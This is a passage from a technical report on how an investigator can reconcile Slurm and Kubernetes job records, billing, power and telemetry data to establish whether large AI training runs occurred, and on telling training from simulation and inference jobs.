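**Jobs never marked as ended.** The database keeps adding allocated hours for the runaway jobs described earlier after they have stopped. Edmon (2021), in *More time than possible*, posted errors from Harvard's cluster. For one resource, the database had counted 3.06 million unit-seconds in one hour, although the cluster's 558 units could supply at most 2.01 million. SchedMD replied that runaway jobs were the most common cause, and Edmon found a few from the day of a software upgrade.

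Slurm's repair can create the opposite error. In *Forcibly end "zombie" jobs?*, Grunewald (2020) quotes another user's warning that the repair leaves the accounting "defective". In the earlier example of a 128-node attempt that ran for two days, the repair would remove 6,144 node-hours from the allocated total. The investigator should therefore ask for any usage reports that the operator saved before the repair.

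**Clock errors** are usually too small to explain a large gap. In most of the United States, November 2026 lasts 721 hours because the clocks go back on the first day. Assuming 720 hours would understate the example's total by 2,000 node-hours, or 0.14%. The clocks would have to be wrong by 70 hours for all 2,000 nodes to produce the whole gap. Slurm's ElapsedRaw field avoids the daylight-saving problem because the database stores times as a running count of seconds.

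**Clusters missing from the database.** An administrator has to register each cluster with slurmdbd. SchedMD's *SlurmDBD cluster name setting* (2014) includes a log with several job starts marked "cluster not registered", and the investigator can search for the same message. A registered cluster may have the setting `nojobs`, which stops Slurm from storing job records. The command `sacctmgr show cluster WithDeleted` lists current clusters and most deleted ones, and the investigator can compare this list with the hardware inventory.

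If 194 nodes ran under Kubernetes for the whole month, they would account for the entire gap in the example. If their Kubernetes events were not exported, the investigator will need audit logs or stored metrics to show what the nodes did.

### Which fields can change, and what the transaction log shows

Operators can change some job details after a job has finished. SchedMD's manual for `sacctmgr` lists six such fields: AdminComment, Comment, DerivedExitCode, Extra, SystemComment and WCKey. Users can change the Comment, Extra and DerivedExitCode of their own jobs, but only an administrator can change AdminComment and SystemComment. None of the six fields affects a job's recorded size or length.

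The manual calls these the only fields that can change, but it also describes an option for changing a finished job's trackable resources (TRES), which can include its GPU count. It warns that this change permanently erases the original value. An investigator should therefore compare the GPU count in AllocTRES with the number of nodes and the original request in SubmitLine. If job 5001 had 128 whole nodes with eight GPUs each, or 1,024 GPUs, but its row listed only 512, the operator would need to explain the difference.

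The manual lists no option for editing a job's start time, end time or node list, although the runaway-job repair sets an end time.

Slurm also keeps a transaction log, which an administrator can print with `sacctmgr show transaction`. Each entry gives the time, the action, the person or program responsible, the records affected and the details. The log covers changes to clusters, accounts, users' access and similar settings, so it should show who deleted an account and when.

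SchedMD does not say whether the log includes edits to individual jobs. The investigator can find out by asking the operator to change the comment on a test job and then print the log. Until then, the absence of an entry for job 5001 is not evidence that nobody edited the job. The log may also have its own limit on how long it keeps entries.

Administrators with direct access to the database may be able to make changes that do not appear in Slurm's log. The investigator should ask who had that access and whether the database software keeps its own audit log. An older backup is also useful, because the records of jobs that finished before it was made should normally match those in the current database.

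### Independent checks

Records from outside the scheduler can contradict its totals, but each covers only part of what happened.

| Source | What it can contradict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | The number of nodes the tenant had and the dates it had them | Whether the nodes were working |
| Reservations | A claim that certain nodes were unavailable or belonged to another user | Which jobs ran on the reserved nodes |
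| Electricity | Idle time on nodes that were drawing heavy power, or jobs on nodes that were switched off | What kind of work the nodes did |
| Hardware inventory | The number of nodes in the scheduler's total, or the type of accelerator | When each node was in use |

If the provider billed for 2,000 nodes and the scheduler's report covers 1,806, the 194 missing nodes explain the gap in the example. The investigator would then ask for the records of whatever managed those nodes.

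Electricity readings are especially useful for checking whether nodes were really idle. Suppose a node uses 10 kilowatts during training and 3 when idle. If the 140,000 unexplained node-hours went to training, the cluster would use 980 megawatt-hours more than if those nodes had been idle, or about 9% of the electricity the recorded jobs would use. The difference should be visible on a meter for the nodes, but it may be harder to see on a meter for the whole building, which also measures cooling and other equipment.

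Energy figures can expose false scheduler records. *Power Outage keeps running jobs accumulate core\*h in DB* (HHLR Admins, 2024) describes a cluster that was off for about four weeks after a power failure in 2024. Slurm kept adding processor time for jobs that had been running when the power failed. Over 20 days of the outage, one user's total was 399,360 CPU-hours, equivalent to 832 processors running continuously, while the energy figure was zero.

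The zero energy reading was informative because the cluster had energy measurement switched on. The usual check for runaway jobs found nothing, but job-end emails showed running times of 28 days on a cluster with a seven-day limit. An investigator can look for such overruns by comparing each attempt's ElapsedRaw with its time limit.

These checks are strongest when different organisations keep the records. A developer that owns its cluster may have written both the inventory and the job database, but its electricity supplier has separate meter readings.

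### Work divided among accounts or providers

Even a complete reconciliation covers only the clusters included in it. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that providers could probably detect developers who split a training run to avoid a reporting threshold. They reason that the parts still add up to the same amount of computation, and that parts running at the same time normally have to exchange a lot of data.

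Under their proposal, providers would first identify every job that might be training, using a threshold well below the legal one. The suggested threshold is 10²⁴ operations when the legal one is 10²⁶, so a job the size of the example's gap would qualify. Providers would then combine each customer's related jobs and refer the customer for inspection if the total computation or its speed was high enough.

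The argument depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can measure each job's hardware, duration and network traffic.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers share information about large jobs with one another or with a central body.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

The assumption about sharing is the weakest. Two providers may each have complete records of half a run, but neither can see the other's. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that sharing is "only partially implemented". They argue that sharing would be technically easy, since providers already collect the data and could use customer numbers instead of names. They see the main obstacle as political, because several countries would have to cooperate.

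They also state that cloud providers already have to verify customers' identities. That conflicts with Egan and Heim's account of US rules in 2023. The Department of Commerce later proposed requiring verification, but the rule never took effect. If providers do not identify customers reliably, they cannot combine the right jobs.

False alarms could be a larger burden than Seferis and Fist suggest. They accept some unnecessary inspections because few companies can afford frontier training, but they would flag any customer computing fast enough to train a frontier model within three to four years. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years requires about 10¹⁸ operations per second, the combined peak of about 1,070 H100s. Many companies that will never train a frontier model could rent that many.

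Seferis and Fist argue from scenarios and did not test the method on providers' records. The one failure they identify would occur if developers learned to train parts of a frontier model with almost no communication between the parts. The experiments they cite used much smaller models, so they do not show whether this is possible. The method also relies on cloud providers' records, so it would cover a developer's own cluster only if the developer reported its jobs in the same way.

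Without shared records, an investigator has to request each provider's records and those of any cluster the developer owns, then reconcile each set before adding up the hours. An investigator who finds that no 10²⁵ FLOP run took place should name the clusters and dates the finding covers.

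## Telling training runs from other large jobs

Even complete job records do not describe what each program did. Language-model training, scientific simulation and a chatbot service can all occupy thousands of accelerators for days. All three may appear in one database, because research projects increasingly run data preparation, training, inference (using a finished model to produce output) and simulation on the same machine, as *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) observes.

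Six features can help distinguish a training run from other large jobs: whether the job started all at once, its size, how long it ran, its restarts, any changes in size, and its final state. A feature is more useful the less often it occurs in other work.

### Scientific simulation

A physics simulation may be the job most easily mistaken for a large training run. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025) describes Frontier-E, a simulation of the universe on 9,000 nodes of the US supercomputer Frontier. Each node has four AMD MI250X GPUs, and the run took 196 hours, so it used about 7.1 million GPU-hours. That is more than the largest Apertus model, which took around 6 million GPU-hours to train on different chips.

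The jobs also work in similar ways. Each MI250X has two halves that can act as separate devices, and Frontier-E ran one process on each half, for a total of 72,000 processes. Each process simulated its own region of space and exchanged data with the others. The program saved a checkpoint after each of its 625 main steps, on average every 19 minutes, because its developers expected a machine of that size to fail every few hours.

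A run like this can leave dozens of attempts in the scheduler records. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) gives an example for Frontier that implies two failures per 100,000 node-hours. At that rate, a 9,000-node job would fail every 5.6 hours, or about 35 times in 196 hours. The implied rate per node is about a tenth of the five failures per thousand node-days typical of the AI clusters described earlier. But the machines differ in age and design, so a low failure rate is not good evidence that a job was a simulation.

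Mistaking Frontier-E for a training run would also lead to an overestimate of its computation. The MI250X can perform at most 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 7.1 million GPU-hours would give 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and at full utilisation 9.7 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold. Frontier-E would have performed about 3 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit format at the sustained speed its developers measured early in the run. The estimate at 40% is 13 times higher because it assumes the speed and number format of AI training.

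Simulations of this type are older than large language models. *PKDGRAV3* (Potter, Stadel and Teyssier, 2016) reports one that used more than 4,000 GPU nodes for just under 80 hours. *Dark Sky Simulations* (2014) reports another that used 12,288 GPU nodes for 34 hours without a failure, to its developers' surprise.

### Inference, data generation and reinforcement learning

Most inference jobs are small. *OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) found that the vast majority of inference jobs on a Harvard cluster used a single node. But some models are too large for one node, so the operator has to split each copy across several nodes that start together. *Workload-Aware Scheduling in Kubernetes 1.36*, by a developer who writes as helayoty, gives distributed training and multi-pod inference as the two examples of work that needs gang scheduling. It explains the purpose of the feature but doesn't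 show how any particular service used it.

A popular service may run hundreds of copies of a model and occupy as many accelerators as a training run. Each copy answers its own requests, so a failed node stops one copy while the others continue.

Batch data generation also uses a finished model, for example to write millions of practice problems for training another one. The work divides into independent pieces. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) recommends job arrays for inference on independent inputs, which would leave many small rows in Slurm instead of one large one. A user can also run all the pieces in a single large job. The storage plan in *SAKURAONE* allows for up to 100 nodes generating data, which is the whole cluster, though this is a planning figure and not an observed job.

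Reinforcement learning combines inference with training. A language model produces answers, another program scores them, and the training program changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The same accelerators can alternate between these tasks, or each task can have its own group. If the groups run as separate jobs, an investigator might mistake the answer-producing jobs for an ordinary service and leave their accelerator-hours out of the training run's total.

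Older job records offer little help in identifying reinforcement learning on large language models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that the Chinese company SenseTime trained computer-vision and reinforcement-learning models on its Helios clusters. Jobs on those clusters averaged 3.7 GPUs in 2020, far fewer than reinforcement learning on a large language model can need.

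### Comparing the five kinds of work

| Work | All-or-nothing start | Size | Duration | Restarts after a node failure | Resizing | Likely end state | Documented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Hundreds or thousands of nodes | Weeks or months, usually over many jobs | The whole program | Possible, by whole groups | Often CANCELLED, but any state is possible | Apertus, on up to 4,096 GPUs |
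| Reinforcement-learning training | Yes for the part that updates the model | Varies widely | Varies widely | The whole program, or only some answer-producing processes | Possible, especially for the answer-producing part | As for pretraining | Helios clusters, but only small jobs |
| Multi-node inference | Yes for each copy of the model | A few nodes per copy, with any number of copies | Until the operator stops it | One copy | Common, as demand changes | CANCELLED or TIMEOUT | Gang scheduling in Kubernetes 1.36, which names this use |
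| Scientific simulation | Yes | Up to a whole supercomputer | 34 to 196 hours in the three examples | The whole program | Uncommon | COMPLETED, or TIMEOUT if another job continues it | Frontier-E, on 9,000 nodes |
| Batch data generation | Unnecessary | Any | Depends on the amount of data | Only the lost piece | Easy | COMPLETED | SAKURAONE's plan for up to 100 nodes |

The rows for pretraining and simulation are based mainly on documented runs. Most entries in the other three rows are expectations based on how the programs work, and the reinforcement learning entries are the least certain.

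In Slurm, an **all-or-nothing start** is almost useless for telling training runs from other large jobs, because a 128-node simulation also normally waits for all its nodes. In Kubernetes, gang scheduling may show that the user needed the pods to start together, but version 1.36 could apply it automatically, even to a data-generation Job that did not need it.

A small job on its own is unlikely to be a frontier training run, but other kinds of work also use large jobs. During the Apertus 1.5 training, the largest workload on the Alps supercomputer belonged to an unrelated project that needed the whole machine. Xu and colleagues' reservation grew from about 150 to 600 nodes, but it also covered related work, including preparation for later stages of development. The size of a reservation is therefore only an upper limit on the size of a training run inside it.

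Tests can also be very large. SAKURAONE's operators ran a standard mathematics benchmark for 389 seconds on 784 of the cluster's 800 GPUs. The Apertus developers tested training speed on up to 4,096 GPUs, the most that the real run used. An investigator can usually exclude such tests because they are short, but only after joining related attempts, because a training job that keeps crashing also leaves rows for short jobs at full size.

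Operators expect training to last longer than most work. *Isambard-AI* (2024), which describes a UK supercomputer for AI research, lists training as jobs that use large numbers of accelerators for days to months, and fine-tuning as shorter, smaller jobs. But the duration of a single job can be misleading. On the two clusters in the Acme study, fewer than 5% of jobs lasted more than a day, which the study attributes to frequent failures during pretraining.

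The length of the joined run is better evidence. According to Coles and colleagues, pretraining of the two Apertus models lasted from March to early August 2025, while each of the three simulations lasted less than nine days. A synchronous program that runs on hundreds of nodes for months is therefore more likely to be training than one that finishes in a week. But three examples are too few to establish a maximum length for simulations, and a climate project could continue one model through a long series of jobs.

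A failure that stops every node is a sign that the job is one connected program. Restarts can therefore help separate training and simulation from inference and data generation, although elastic training can also continue after losing a group of nodes.

**Resizing.** A job that continues with fewer nodes is less likely to be a simulation. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* explains that some AI training can continue after losing a node, giving up only that node's contribution to the current step. If a fluid or climate simulation loses a node, it loses part of the space it is modelling and has to go back to a checkpoint.

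Inference services also change size, but they grow and shrink with demand, often at similar times each day. An elastic training job normally shrinks when hardware fails, so each reduction should match a node event. An investigator can check for these matches, but a reduction without one doesn't rule out training, because training on spare capacity may also shrink when other users need the machines.

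**End state.** A job's final state reflects how people manage their jobs as much as what the jobs do. It also depends on the submission script, which can exit with code zero even after the main program has failed. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* calls exit status an unreliable indicator of success for this reason.

### Job records from language-model projects

*SAKURAONE* has unusually clear data because only one project used the cluster. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the project further trained two existing models of about 70 billion parameters on Japanese medical text. The cluster had 100 nodes with eight H100 GPUs each and used Slurm.

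| Job size | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 node | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| 2 to 4 nodes | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| 5 to 16 nodes | 10.3% | 22.1% |
| 17 nodes or more | 3.3% | 73.3% |

Jobs on 17 or more nodes were mainly for further pretraining. Of those on 17 to 32 nodes, 13.6% ran for more than a week without stopping. An investigator could find most of the project's training by looking at about one job in thirty.

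Cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5% of all GPU time. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of jobs but only 0.3% of GPU time, because most failed early. The operators explain that developers often cannot predict how many steps a model needs, so they set a high limit, watch the results and cancel the job when training stops being useful. A job marked CANCELLED can therefore be a success, but it can also be a failure, because some users cancelled jobs after hardware faults.

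These runs were below frontier scale. A 32-node job that ran for a week at 40% of the H100's peak speed would perform about 6 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the EU threshold. Even the whole cluster running at that speed for all four months would perform only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The Acme study found a similar pattern in 2023. It covers six months of jobs on Seren and Kalos, two Shanghai AI Laboratory clusters with a total of 4,704 A100 GPUs. On Kalos, pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs but used 94.0% of GPU time. Evaluation, which tests models during and after training, made up 92.9% of jobs and used 0.8% of GPU time. Pretraining jobs often used more than 100 GPUs, while evaluation jobs typically used fewer than four.

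Cancelled jobs made up about 7% of all jobs on the two clusters but used more than 60% of GPU resources. Unstable training and stuck programs, which also cause restarts, led developers to cancel jobs.

Cancelled jobs used most of the GPU time in both studies, but only 14% on Meta's larger research cluster. A large cancelled job is therefore consistent with training, but there is no typical share of cancelled GPU time to look for.

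The link between size and pretraining may also be weaker on other clusters. The clusters in both studies existed to develop language models, and the Acme study left out the laboratory's clusters for autonomous driving and scientific research. The laboratory served its models to users from a separate cluster, so there were no large inference jobs to mistake for training. On Frontier, picking the largest jobs would find simulations like Frontier-E.

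### How little the scheduler identifies

Someone who knows a cluster can often label its jobs. The Acme researchers did so using each job's production division and details such as its name. An outside investigator may not know what the names mean.

Balamurugan and Bush collected records of about 500,000 Slurm jobs from all users of Harvard's Kempner AI cluster, hoping to predict how fast different models would run there. They could identify only 903 jobs, or 0.2%, as similar to vLLM, a widely used inference program. They concluded that the scheduler's data show how a job used a GPU, but not what work it did.

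An investigator with permission to read job scripts could probably identify more than 903 inference jobs. Balamurugan and Bush chose not to read the scripts, to protect users' privacy. They were looking for details of inference, such as the model and its speed, and did not test whether the records could reveal training. Large training runs may be easier to recognise because few other jobs use as many nodes for as long.

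Nobody appears to have published a test of a classifier that uses only scheduler fields on frontier-scale jobs, although a cloud provider could have a private one. Public datasets for this research usually include other measurements. For example, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of labelled jobs for testing classifiers. The underlying data include processor, GPU and memory use and file-system logs as well as job records.

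Even a proper test would have few examples. If a classifier identified all 20 known frontier runs in a test, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level. The known runs would probably also come from developers who had not tried to hide them.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When target runs are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements.

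Suppose an investigator has records of 2,000 large jobs, with related attempts already joined, and 20 of them are training runs of the kind the investigator is looking for. A classifier catches 95% of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,980. It therefore flags

20 × 0.95 = 19 target runs and

1,980 × 0.05 = 99 other jobs.

Only 19 of the 118 flagged jobs (16%) are training runs, so an investigator who reported every flagged job as a training run would be wrong about five times out of six.

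The table changes one number at a time.

| Target runs among 2,000 jobs | Other jobs wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 20 | 1% | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 200 | 5% | 190 | 90 | 68% |
| 2 | 5% | about 2 | about 100 | 2% |

The same classifier is much more useful on a cluster built for language models than on a general scientific supercomputer, because target runs are more common there. An investigator needs to estimate how common they are on a given cluster before deciding what a flag means.

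The calculation also gives a way to judge individual features:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of target runs flagged ÷ share of other jobs flagged).

Here the odds before the flag are 20 to 1,980, or 1 to 99. The classifier is 19 times as likely to flag a target run as another job, so the odds become 19 to 99, which is again a probability of 16%. A feature that is equally common in both groups leaves the odds unchanged, and an all-or-nothing start in Slurm is about equally common in both. To raise the probability from 1% to 90%, the combined evidence would have to be about 890 times as common among target runs as among other jobs.

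A second test could improve the result. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 18 target runs and five others, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two tests based on scheduler records would probably make many of the same mistakes. Frontier-E, for example, would pass a test for size, and its size would also help it pass a test for restarts. A second test based on a different source would be more likely to make independent mistakes.

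### What utilisation and power data add

Measurements of how a job used its accelerators can help distinguish training runs from other large jobs, and some operators already collect them. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) describes how computing centres summarise each job as a "footprint" of averages and maximums for measurements such as GPU utilisation. Centres can use footprints to classify jobs or find faulty ones. Applying machine learning to the full series of measurements is feasible but harder, because jobs differ in length and size.

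An investigator may already have some of these data without recognizing them. On the Harvard cluster, a monitoring program called jobstats stores a summary of each job's measurements in Slurm's AdminComment field, and about 92% of jobs have one. The summary is encoded, so it can look like meaningless text in an export.

Average GPU utilisation helps filter out idle jobs but does not identify training. On SAKURAONE, the median was 98.4% for jobs of 17 to 32 nodes and around 20% for jobs of one or two nodes, many of which prepared data or tested models. But Frontier-E spent 91% of its running time on GPU work, and the Harvard jobs that resembled inference services had a median utilisation of 83%.

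Tensor-core activity can help distinguish some of these jobs. Tensor cores are the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices, and language models rely heavily on them. Some monitoring systems record how active they are. A simulation that uses ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would show little tensor-core activity, but inference and some benchmarks also use tensor cores, so this measurement would not separate them from training.

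Storage traffic can also help. Each process in a simulation may hold a different part of the simulated space, and the program has to save them all. Frontier-E's checkpoints were 150 to 180 terabytes each. In training, many groups of accelerators hold copies of the same model, and the program needs to save only one. In a common training setup described in the Acme study, the parameters and the other data needed to resume take 14 bytes per parameter, which gives

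405 × 10⁹ × 14 = 5.7 × 10¹² bytes,

or 5.7 terabytes, for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A job on thousands of nodes that regularly writes more than 100 terabytes is therefore unlikely to be training a model of that size. Smaller checkpoints are less informative because some simulations have little to save.

Network traffic would help separate training from data generation, which needs little communication between nodes. Heim and colleagues expect regular communication to be one sign of a frontier training run, but simulations also exchange data at every step. The investigator needs readings from each node's own network ports. On SAKURAONE, the network switches counted traffic from all jobs together, so the operators could not assign it to individual jobs.

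Averages and infrequent readings can also hide what a job was doing. Balamurugan and Bush found that averages over a whole inference job included the slow startup period. Counting only the time when the job was answering requests raised the average activity of the GPU's processing units from 21% to 51% and average power from 132 to 189 watts. Readings taken once a minute can miss the short bursts of communication within each training step.

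A classifier can combine several such measurements. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy at separating training from other work on nodes of up to eight GPUs, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest unfamiliar workloads. Frontier runs use hundreds or thousands of nodes, so accuracy at that scale is uncertain.

Power readings over several days may help identify inference services. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) modelled a data center using records of 98,000 batch jobs at MIT and 44 million requests to language models on Microsoft's cloud. In the model, users' requests affected power quickly, so power use followed a strong daily pattern and was higher on weekdays. A burst of new batch jobs had much less effect because the jobs could wait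 in a queue.

A large job whose power rises every afternoon and falls at night is more likely to be serving users than training. Steady power does not rule out inference, because data generation can continue at the same rate all night. The investigator needs readings for the job's own nodes, because a meter for the whole building could miss the daily pattern. In the power model, batch jobs filled the capacity that inference left idle, which made the total flatter.
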